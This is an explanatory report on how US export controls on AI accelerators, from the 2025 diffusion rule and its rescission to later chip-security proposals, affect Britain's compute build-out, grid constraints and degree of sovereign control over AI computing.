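| Most it could place in Britain after filling its allowance outside the top tier | 75,000 | 25,000 |

The British company did not have to build in Britain. It could have put all 100,000 accelerators in Norway, where electricity is cheaper, or in Texas. The American company could have sent 50,000 to Britain only if it had none in any other foreign country. If it had placed its full allowance of 25,000 in the middle tier, which would have taken at least four countries with a limit of 7,000 each, Britain would have competed with 17 other allies for the remaining 25,000. Once the company reached its foreign limit, every further accelerator in Britain would have required another in the United States.

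This limit would probably not have held back American investment in Britain much at first, because the big American cloud companies already kept most of their accelerators in the United States. It applied only to operators with universal approval, so an American company that stayed out of large middle-tier projects could have supplied its British sites under the AIA exception with no ceiling. Because the rule counted chips that a company owned, an American company close to its limit could apparently also have rented capacity in Britain from a British owner. Over time that might have favoured British-owned data centres, although BIS could have changed how it counted chips.

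To get universal approval, a British operator would have had to accept a good deal of American supervision. It would have had to obey US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, which normally bind only Americans, and show that it did not depend on advanced chips from restricted countries. BIS would have required a full count of the operator's chips twice a year and 180 days' notice before shipments to a new data centre. The operator would also have had to let BIS review its records on site, which the agency has no power to do in Britain without such an agreement.

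### Model weights and the 10^26 threshold

The diffusion rule also extended export controls to AI models for the first time, requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could run the model, strip out its safeguards and copy it without limit, so a single theft might be impossible to undo.

The control covered models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Models with published weights were exempt. Closed models were also exempt if their training took less computation than would be needed to match the best published model, because there would be little reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore rise as published models improved.

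Isambard-AI's 5,448 modules can each perform up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At about 40% of that speed, which large training runs commonly reach, the modules would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations. The cloud company's 100,000 H100s, also running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need about a month. The rule would therefore have affected a private company working at the frontier but not British public research.

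BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a plant and its accelerators as the plant's essential equipment. If a British company had trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Leeds, the weights would therefore have come under the EAR, even if every engineer who worked on the model was British. The company could have stored the weights in Britain, in other top-tier countries, or at its own sites elsewhere outside the restricted group, as long as the storage met the American security conditions. It would have needed a licence to give them to a Swiss customer, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

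The Swiss customer could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restriction on access through applications or programming interfaces. The US government did not use export law against running models until June 2026.

### The argument over the rule

BIS's case began, as in 2023, with reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The headquarters test already prohibited those sales, but a seller who needs no licence for an ordinary customer files nothing with BIS, so the agency may never learn that a customer has a Chinese parent company. With a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would have known where large orders were going and could have insisted on security before the chips left. This is a good argument for scrutiny in countries with a record of diversion, but a much weaker one for capping exports to Switzerland.

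BIS also expected the next generation of models to make weapons and cyberattacks easier to develop, and argued that keeping the largest clusters in a few countries would give governments time to understand each generation before it spread. Another aim was to preserve the American lead in AI, which explains why American operators had to keep half their computing power in the United States even though theft from a data centre in Britain was hardly a greater danger than theft from an American one.

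AI and chip companies disagreed about the rule. Nvidia and AMD argued that it would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on America for AI. But other AI companies publicly supported it, the law firm Steptoe notes in Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was one of them.

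Nvidia and AMD stood to lose sales, which is a reason for caution about their forecast. In early 2025 Chinese manufacturers could not make enough advanced accelerators for their own market, and most middle-tier countries were far from buying 50,000 H100s. The forecast is more convincing over a longer period. A government planning data centres that will run into the 2030s has to consider who will supply them then, and BIS had announced no caps beyond 2027. Even a generous cap might have persuaded such a government to look for a second supplier.

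Middle-tier governments also objected strongly, ABC News reported. The European Commission said that the whole EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits, and that its members were an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security threat. A middle-tier government could improve its position through assurances to Washington and approved operators, but for Poland this meant negotiating for terms it had enjoyed until January, without being told why it had lost them. BIS never answered this objection in the text of the rule. That should have worried Britain too, because it could not be sure of staying in the top tier without knowing exactly why it was there.

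### The announcement of 13 May

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three reasons for dropping the rule: it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". BIS said a replacement would follow, but gave no date and did not name the trusted countries.

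BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, all aimed mainly at China. The first warned companies against using advanced Chinese chips, and named several in Huawei's Ascend series. BIS thought their design or production had probably broken US export rules. If so, General Prohibition 10, the existing ban on knowingly using or servicing illegally traded items, would cover the chips even outside the United States. BIS's original press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that BIS replaced the release within days. The current version mentions only alerting the industry to the risks.

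Few British buyers would have wanted Ascend chips, and the government had already ordered Huawei's equipment out of the country's 5G networks. The warning still limited Britain's options, because Huawei was the most developed alternative to the American designers. Switching to its chips to escape dependence on US export law could now have put a British data centre in breach of that law.

The second document dealt with training AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the document relied on existing catch-all controls, which can require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled transactions if a company knows of a forbidden use. A cloud company could be liable if it knew a customer from a restricted country was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This restriction was much narrower than the certificate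 in the diffusion rule, which would have stopped a British owner from renting chips to a Polish company for a large but entirely civilian project.

The third document listed the checks a supplier should make and the warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. It created more work for compliance departments but did not cap how much an honest customer could buy.

### Eighteen months on the books

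The press release did not repeal the diffusion rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it as part of the remote access rule. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later.

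Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, whether BIS could suspend a rule in this way. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, so BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO cannot make BIS enforce the rule, so shipments continued as before.

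The decision left companies with a legal risk. A supplier that sent 2,000 H100s to a company in Manchester in August 2025 without asking for a certificate would have broken the regulation as written, while relying on BIS's public promise not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case, and that General Prohibition 10 could add to the risk because it also applies to later use of the chips. A prosecution was unlikely, because the supplier could say that it had done what BIS told it to do. A cautious British buyer could have reduced the risk by signing the certificate anyway.

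The rule's suspension left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to Chinese companies outside China. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved that test from its own section of the EAR into the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the test dated from 2023 and still applied, and that its promise of non-enforcement had never covered buyers with headquarters or parents in restricted countries, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

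By this reading, a data centre in Slough with a parent company in Beijing had needed a licence for its accelerators all along. Its suppliers may have gone more than a year without knowing this. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stronger controls, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips illicitly to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. BIS did not say so, but if it thought no such sales had happened, it would have had little reason to reassure operators about chips already in use.

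### Gains and losses for Britain

The rescission spared British companies the certificate and the controls on model weights. They could again resell accelerators to Switzerland, or rent them to a Polish company for a training run of any size. Gulf investors could own large data centres in Britain without a licence for the chips, and American operators no longer had to match their foreign capacity with capacity at home. However, few British companies operated at a scale where the restrictions would have hurt them.

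In May 2025 Britain lost a written commitment on its access to chips. The diffusion rule had listed it as one of 18 allies, put no limit on what its companies could buy and set a presumption of approval for any licences they still needed. Britain's access then depended on an enforcement policy that BIS could change and on a replacement rule whose contents nobody outside the US government knew.

Britain also lost an advantage over its competitors. Companies with universal approval would have had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in 19 countries, including Britain. Some of that investment might have gone to Britain, although much of it would have gone to Scandinavia or North America because of Britain's high electricity prices. Two days after BIS dropped the rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.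 Under the diffusion rule, a company with universal approval could have placed no more than 7% of its computing power in the UAE, and one with national approval there would have been allowed about 320,000 H100s in 2027.

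## May 2025 to spring 2026: a British build-out on American chips

In July 2025, two months after BIS dropped the diffusion rule, the British government published a plan for using many more American accelerators. In September Nvidia said that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 of them. By December 2026 two of the largest planned projects had stalled. Microsoft had left one, which could not get enough grid electricity until the 2030s, and OpenAI had paused the other, citing regulation and energy costs.

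### The Compute Roadmap

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) budgeted up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. Up to £750 million was for the revived national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which the government hoped to switch on in 2027. More than £1 billion was for the AIRR, whose speed was to grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS".

The starting figure matches Isambard-AI's advertised 8-bit speed. On that measure, 420 exaflops would take about 106,000 H100s or 47,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. At the same price per exaflop, another £1 billion would add a little under 100 of the 400 exaflops the government still needs. The government is therefore relying on future chips to do about four times as much work per pound, which they may well do by 2030. The roadmap also does not specify how many bits the numbers in each calculation should have. Nvidia's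 latest chips process 4-bit numbers at least twice as fast as 8-bit ones, so the government could get much closer to 420 just by quoting the 4-bit speed.

The AIRR has grown only modestly so far. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to Dawn that Hazell describes as roughly six times as fast. Dawn was much smaller than Isambard-AI, so the AIRR is probably still at less than a tenth of its target. Its next big machine, a £750 million supercomputer, is not due until 2030.

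The roadmap forecast that private companies would provide the vast majority of Britain's AI computing, and that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the capacity of all its existing data centres. To attract these data centres, the government would designate AI Growth Zones, where it helps developers with planning permission and grid connections. Each zone was meant to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one more than a gigawatt. The government had designated five zones by early 2026, according to the first progress report on its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. They are in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Lanarkshire, and north and south Wales.

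According to the roadmap, private companies had invested £44 billion in British AI data centres over the previous 12 months. Two months later, the government gave the same figure for investment in the whole AI and technology sector since it took office. The broader description is safer to use, and much of the total is investment that companies had announced but not yet made.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

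Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House published the text as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, which creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. It mentions chips once, in a line about promoting American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". It does not promise Britain any chips, priority in buying them or an exemption from future export controls.

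The memorandum would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, which gave Washington a reason to hold it back. The United States suspended the memorandum in December 2025. British officials said the suspension followed American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods.

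Talks resumed in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) found that the deal had been only partly revived by late October. The two sides still disagreed about Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Chip sales did not depend on the outcome, because the memorandum contained nothing about them that the United States could suspend. But the episode showed that Washington would use technology cooperation as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute.

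### What the companies promised

American technology companies announced more than £31 billion of their own investments during the visit, according to the UK government's September 2025 press release *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion, about half for cloud and AI infrastructure and the rest for running its British business. Google's £5 billion also included research and engineering, so the total overstates what the companies planned to spend on data centres and chips.

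The Nvidia pledge overlaps with the others. NVIDIA (2025) said that it and partners such as Nscale and CoreWeave would invest up to £11 billion and deploy up to 120,000 Blackwell chips, with data centres in operation by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company, and CoreWeave, an American one, both build data centres and rent out accelerators. Nscale was to install up to 60,000 of the chips, and Fortune (2025) reports that this number included those for Microsoft and OpenAI. An Nvidia executive told reporters that CoreWeave's share brought the total to 120,000, according to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*, but the companies gave far less detail about where CoreWeave's chips would go.

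The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described Nvidia's pledge in firmer terms than Nvidia did. In Computer Weekly's *UK government signs US partnership to deliver Europe’s largest AI factory*, he says Nvidia had committed to supplying 120,000 chips within 12 months, whereas Nvidia's summary gives the figure as "up to" 120,000.

If each chip scores about 36,000 TPP, as a B200 does, 120,000 of them total 4.3 billion TPP, or 50 times Isambard-AI's total. That is also more than five times what the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier country such as Poland import over three years.

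| Pledge of September 2025 | What was promised | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nscale, Loughton | 23,040 chips, running by early 2027 | No grid power until the 2030s; Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 |
| OpenAI and Nscale, Stargate UK | 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused since April 2026 |
| Google | £5 billion over two years, including a data centre at Waltham Cross | Data centre opened in September 2025 |
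| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion, including a Scottish site with the British firm DataVita | Scottish site made part of the Lanarkshire Growth Zone |

More pledges followed in June 2026. AMD promised up to £2 billion over five years, and the cloud company Nebius promised about £1.7 billion to expand its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, Hazell reports. BT and Nscale planned data centres at three BT sites, since using existing sites may shorten the wait for electricity. In October Nvidia offered British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*.

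### Loughton's missing grid connection

Microsoft and Nscale planned to build what they called Britain's largest supercomputer on a scaffolding yard in Loughton, north-east of London. It was to draw 50 megawatts at first and up to 90 later. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the date for installing the chips.

Planning permission took until the middle of 2026. The town council and residents had objected, partly over local power and water supplies, and the investment minister wrote to the district council urging it to approve the site. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* reports that the site was originally due to be switched on by the end of 2026. That would have left about six months for construction, even if electricity had been available.

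UK Power Networks, which owns the local grid, reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft then ended its contract. It told ITPro that the decision concerned "a single site" and gave no public reason (*Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*). Nscale blamed the site's problems on a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking for other sources of power. It has reportedly discussed installing gas-powered fuel cells on site with the Californian supplier Bloom Energy.

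Microsoft and Nscale are still working together on data centres with Nvidia chips in Norway, Portugal and Texas. If Nscale had been unable to get the chips, those projects would have been at risk too. A more likely explanation is that the Essex site had no power and no other customer.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

Stargate UK was the British branch of OpenAI's worldwide data centre programme, and part of it was to go in the north-eastern Growth Zone. OpenAI never announced a firm order. It said it would explore taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and might later expand to 31,000.

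OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it would go ahead once "regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the regulatory worry was mainly about copyright and suggests that wider uncertainties may also have played a part. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing.

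A rough estimate supports the complaint about energy. If Stargate UK used as much power per chip as Loughton, its 8,000 chips would draw about 17 megawatts. In 2023 industrial customers paid about 26p per kilowatt-hour in Britain and 6.5p in the United States, so a year's electricity would cost about £40 million in Britain and £10 million in the United States. Loughton's reported budget is £2 billion for 23,040 chips, and at that rate a site for 8,000 would cost around £700 million to build. Over five years, the extra cost of British electricity would add about a fifth to that sum. A large customer could negotiate a better price, but the difference is big enough to make a company build elsewhere, especially one trying to save money.

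Chips were apparently available for the project. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI did not take up the Nvidia chips it had lined up, and that Google has since agreed to take capacity at a separate Nscale site in west London.

### How far chip supply held Britain back

Accelerators were nevertheless scarce worldwide. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers waited eight to eleven months for an H100 in 2023. By early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, but demand then caught up with supply again. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes "material shortages" of GPUs and of the memory chips used with them. *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (Kelly, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's data centre revenue had risen 117% in a year and that supply was still a concern.

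Rental prices followed the same course. Some cloud companies charged around $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at about $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. That rise of nearly 40%, for a chip more than three years old, is good evidence of a shortage. At the March price, Nvidia's gift to safety researchers, worth $50 million a year, would rent about 2,400 H100s, fewer than half the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI.

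The shortage raised costs everywhere, though, not just in Britain. A start-up in Leeds can rent an H100 in Texas over the internet at the price an American company pays. If the start-up cannot afford that, the British government could give it more money or more time on a public machine, but neither would reduce Nvidia's backlog of orders.

The excess demand for public machines is also weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it looks. The UK government admitted in the roadmap that its systems were "routinely oversubscribed" and that researchers were going elsewhere or limiting their ambitions. But researchers do not pay the market price for time on a public supercomputer, so more will apply than it can serve unless the government buys a lot of spare capacity. Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivered every module Britain ordered for Bristol, and the AIRR did not grow further because in 2024 the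 government cancelled plans to spend more on it.

Electricity is an obstacle more specific to Britain. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while the largest American sites for training AI models now draw close to a gigawatt, about 200 times as much. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, as at Loughton, a gigawatt would run about 460,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Nvidia and its partners pledged for the whole of Britain.

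The pledged 120,000 chips would need about 260 megawatts, less than 1% of Britain's peak electricity demand of about 45 gigawatts. The country can generate that much, but the local grid may not be able to deliver it where a developer owns land. Developers also have to queue for grid connections. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* cites a count of 315 data centre projects in the queue, which have asked for 73 gigawatts in total. That is 12 times the roadmap's estimate of what Britain will need by 2030, so developers will never build most of these projects.

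The energy regulator, Ofgem, thinks many of the applications are speculative. It has proposed charging data centre developers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection, ITPro reports. A 90-megawatt site like Loughton would pay between £21 million and £64 million. The charge should drive out applicants who have land but no customer, but it would also be hard on small British firms that need to raise the money. UK Power Networks offers some developers connections that start small and grow, or that it can cut back when the grid is busy. These suit companies that can pause a training run better than companies that answer users' questions all day.

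From May 2025 to the end of 2026, British capacity depended less on getting chips than on getting power to them and finding someone to pay. This could change if Britain fixed its grid, because more buyers would then compete for the same chips, or if the United States decided which buyers to serve first.

### American rules on who comes first

Nvidia decides for itself which customers to supply first when it cannot supply them all. Three American measures could influence that choice or add conditions to it.

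President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of companies can propose packages of American chips, networking equipment, models and applications for particular foreign markets. The Commerce Department selects packages, which qualify for US government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Companies can propose packages for any country that US law allows them to supply, including Britain. In October 2025 the department began asking industry how to run the programme. AI exports were still on the agenda when a British trade delegation that included Nscale met department officials in June 2026, according to techUK (2026).

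British buyers gain little from the programme's help with export licences, which they do not need, and British data centres can usually borrow privately. The programme also does not reserve chips for anyone. But if the US government backed a large package for India or Saudi Arabia, Nvidia would have a reason to fill that order promptly, and other buyers might wait longer.

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to buyers in the United States before selling them to a country of concern. Countries of concern were mainly the restricted countries, so the requirement would not normally have applied to sales to Britain, and it might have freed some chips for allies. An earlier draft went further, stating a policy of restricting exports to foreign buyers in general while Americans were still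 waiting for chips. Nvidia opposed the bill and said it never deprived American customers to serve others. Congress left the measure out of the final defence act in December 2025.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China. To get a licence, an exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them. The policy gives British customers no such protection, so they could have to compete with Chinese buyers for the chips that American customers don't buy.

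The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that exported AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). As introduced in May 2025, the bill covered controlled chips going to any foreign country, including Britain, and gave the industry six months after enactment to comply. It was still going through Congress in late April 2026.

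One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in London could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai, but distinguishing Slough from Paris would require much more precise timing.

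Location checks might help British buyers, because BIS would have less reason to fear that chips sold to Britain were ending up in China. But a maker could not ship a new accelerator to Bristol until it had added the checks, so any delay in developing them would hold up British deliveries along with everyone else's. Once the chip was running, it would still be subject to location checks under a law that Britain had no part in writing.

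## Who controls the accelerators on British soil: measurements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 researchers at Oxford told MPs that Britain hosted about 4% of the world's AI computing power but had sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies owned and ran most of the rest, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The size of that gap depends on how "sovereign" control is defined, and definitions vary.

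*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that "sovereign" can describe a capability located in a country, or one that a company or group in that country also owns. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), an MP proposed a stricter test, under which sovereign technology is something "a foreign power could not switch off". Suppliers tend to use the word more loosely. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes British firms that use NVIDIA chips as running on "sovereign AI deployments". Below, sovereign compute means computing power that a state can direct without the consent of a foreign company or government, unless a source uses its own definition.

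### Location, ownership and the chip's designer

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality of company owns the data centres, and what nationality of company supplied the accelerators. They put these questions to nine leading public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had accelerators, and 24 of those countries had equipment for training AI.

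A count of regions does not measure how many chips each one contains, and it leaves out public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI. But the same three questions apply to any machine, including those Britain has built or planned since 2023.

| Site in Britain | Who runs the machines | Who designed the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol | Nvidia (US) |
| Dawn and Zenith, Cambridge | University of Cambridge | Intel and AMD (US) |
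| CoreWeave in Lanarkshire (planned) | CoreWeave (US), working with DataVita (UK) | Nvidia (US) |
| Loughton (stalled) | Nscale (UK), for Microsoft (US) until October 2026 | Nvidia (US) |

All four sites are in Britain and depend on American chip designers, so they differ only in who runs them. It is hard to assign a single nationality even to that, because three different companies can own the building, the chips and the software that manages the chips.

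*Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), from CITP, a trade policy centre at the University of Sussex, counted 348 working data centre sites in Britain at the end of 2025, with about 2 gigawatts of electrical capacity. About 65% were colocation centres, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and tenants bring their own servers. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had only 16 sites of their own, but they can also be tenants in other companies' buildings. The landlord's nationality is therefore a poor guide to who can use the chips, since a British landlord could cut the power to an American tenant's servers but could not run a program on them.

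CITP lists 117 operators of British data centres, and the ten largest groups have about three-fifths of the capacity. That is less concentrated than CITP's description of the data centres as almost entirely in the hands of a few global companies. The figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that store bank records and host websites, so they are a poor guide to who owns the accelerators.

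### American operators outside America

A government can claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how far this could extend American authority over data centres in other countries. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had "any sovereign compute projects". They checked the results by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects had published how many chips they had or planned, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

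| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these included many of the most expensive. The estimate's main weakness is that some of the investment has no identified operator. The American share would stay at 48% if none of that investment had an American operator, and would rise to 84% if all of it did. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75% by value. The researchers started with a list of well-known cloud companies and counted them as operators unless a check showed otherwise, which may have made large American firms easier to identify than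 small local ones.

Richardson and colleagues gave no separate estimate for Britain, and they stopped collecting data a year before the big British pledges of September 2025. Their global result is still useful as a warning against equating local data centres with local control. They combined it with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

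By this rough calculation, the US government could claim some legal authority over about three-quarters of the world's computing power. The researchers acknowledge that such a claim is weaker than control, because Washington might also need the operator's cooperation and an agreement with the host country. They also found that every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers a narrower group of projects, those that governments back in the name of national AI. It tracks 185 of them. Of the more than 170 that involve infrastructure or models, over three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half have a known American partner. Nvidia is known to supply 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the real share is probably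 higher because some governments have not named their chips.

CNAS concludes that a government that builds its own data centre to avoid American clouds only moves its dependence to another part of the American supply chain. Britain is a good example. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists it among a handful of places with working programmes in compute, models and data, but a country could have that breadth even if Nvidia supplied all its accelerators. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April 2026, though this could reflect less disclosure as well as less dependence.

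### How the Oxford researchers may have reached 0.1%

The Oxford estimate is the only one of these figures that separates hosting from control in Britain specifically. Outsiders cannot check it, because the announcement contains no method, list of machines or definition of "sovereign control". The researchers presented their work, including this figure, to parliamentarians in short meetings. They had prepared a script of under five minutes, according to *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026).

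Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said that foreign cloud providers "overwhelmingly owned and operated" British AI infrastructure, which suggests that the definition was based on who owns and operates the machines. The definition cannot have required British-designed chips or freedom from US export law, because even the public machines in Bristol and Cambridge would fail that test and the British share would be close to zero. The 0.1% probably consists of machines that British institutions own and run.

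If so, it should include Isambard-AI, whose total of about 86 million TPP would then be at most 0.1% of the world's AI compute. In that case, 4% of that compute would be at least 3.4 billion TPP, or about 218,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw about 150 megawatts at full power, less than a tenth of the data centre capacity that CITP counted. The two Oxford figures are therefore compatible with each other and with what is known about British data centres, though this does not confirm either of them.

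An article by CNAS (2025) put America's share of compute at 75% and said that Britain "controls" 3%. The 3% is close to the Oxford figure for hosting but about 30 times the one for control. CNAS most likely counted compute by location, as most international comparisons do. Using the 3% as a measure of British control would greatly overstate it.

Another common figure is that five companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute. Liz Kendall cited it as technology secretary when she warned about the concentration of AI in a few American firms, according to *UK must seize initiative on AI or be left at its mercy*. It probably comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because the companies do not publish full lists of their chips, Epoch AI estimates the totals from Nvidia's statements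 about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

A chip's owner is also not always its user. Microsoft rents accelerators from Nscale and other specialist firms, and those chips count as the specialists' property even when Microsoft decides what runs on them. More important for British customers, the big cloud companies rent out many of their own chips, and the customers choose the work but need the owner's systems to reach the machines.

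### Few British customers change cloud provider

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had 30% to 40% of the market for renting basic computing resources in Britain and the European Economic Area. Google came third with 5% to 10%. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and fewer than 1% changed provider in a year.

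Part of the reason is that providers charge fees to move data out. Their services also differ, so a customer who switches has to rewrite software and retrain staff. A company that chose AWS in 2018 for its website may therefore keep using AWS when it wants accelerators, without considering who could cut off its access.

The CMA's market shares cover all cloud computing, but the accelerator business is different because few customers rented accelerators directly, and most of those were AI developers. The CMA did not think this had yet changed competition much. British hospitals and banks probably depend more on American clouds for ordinary computing than for AI.

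The CMA recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for strategic market status, a designation that would let it set rules for their conduct. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes how the CMA later accepted voluntary commitments to address its concerns. Lower fees and better compatibility would help a customer leave a provider before a dispute, but they would not stop the US government from ordering the provider to drop that customer.

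### Cutting off a customer of an American cloud

A cloud customer has no physical access to the machines it rents. It sends requests over the internet to the provider's control plane, the software that allocates and monitors the provider's machines. The control plane checks the customer's identity, chooses free servers, loads the customer's software and connects it to storage. It can also refuse requests and stop servers that are already running. Awad warned MPs that servers in Britain "could become unusable" if the cloud companies or their governments restricted access.

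Suppose a British research institute is training a model on 500 accelerators in an American-owned cloud region near London, and the US government forbids American companies from serving the institute.

The order itself has good precedents. The United States has sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and American companies that provide them with services risk fines, while the companies' staff risk prison, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). In June 2026 the US government also used export law to withdraw two AI models from foreign users.

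The provider would then block the institute's account. This has already happened to individuals. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, lost his Microsoft email account in 2025, and the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost has reportedly lost accounts with Google and Amazon. Microsoft says that it disconnected one sanctioned official and never suspended its services to the court, so MPs go beyond the evidence when they cite the Khan case as proof that a foreign power can switch off an institution. Applying these cases to accelerators in Britain is an inference, but technically a safe one, because a cloud provider checks the account before it supplies either email or computing power.

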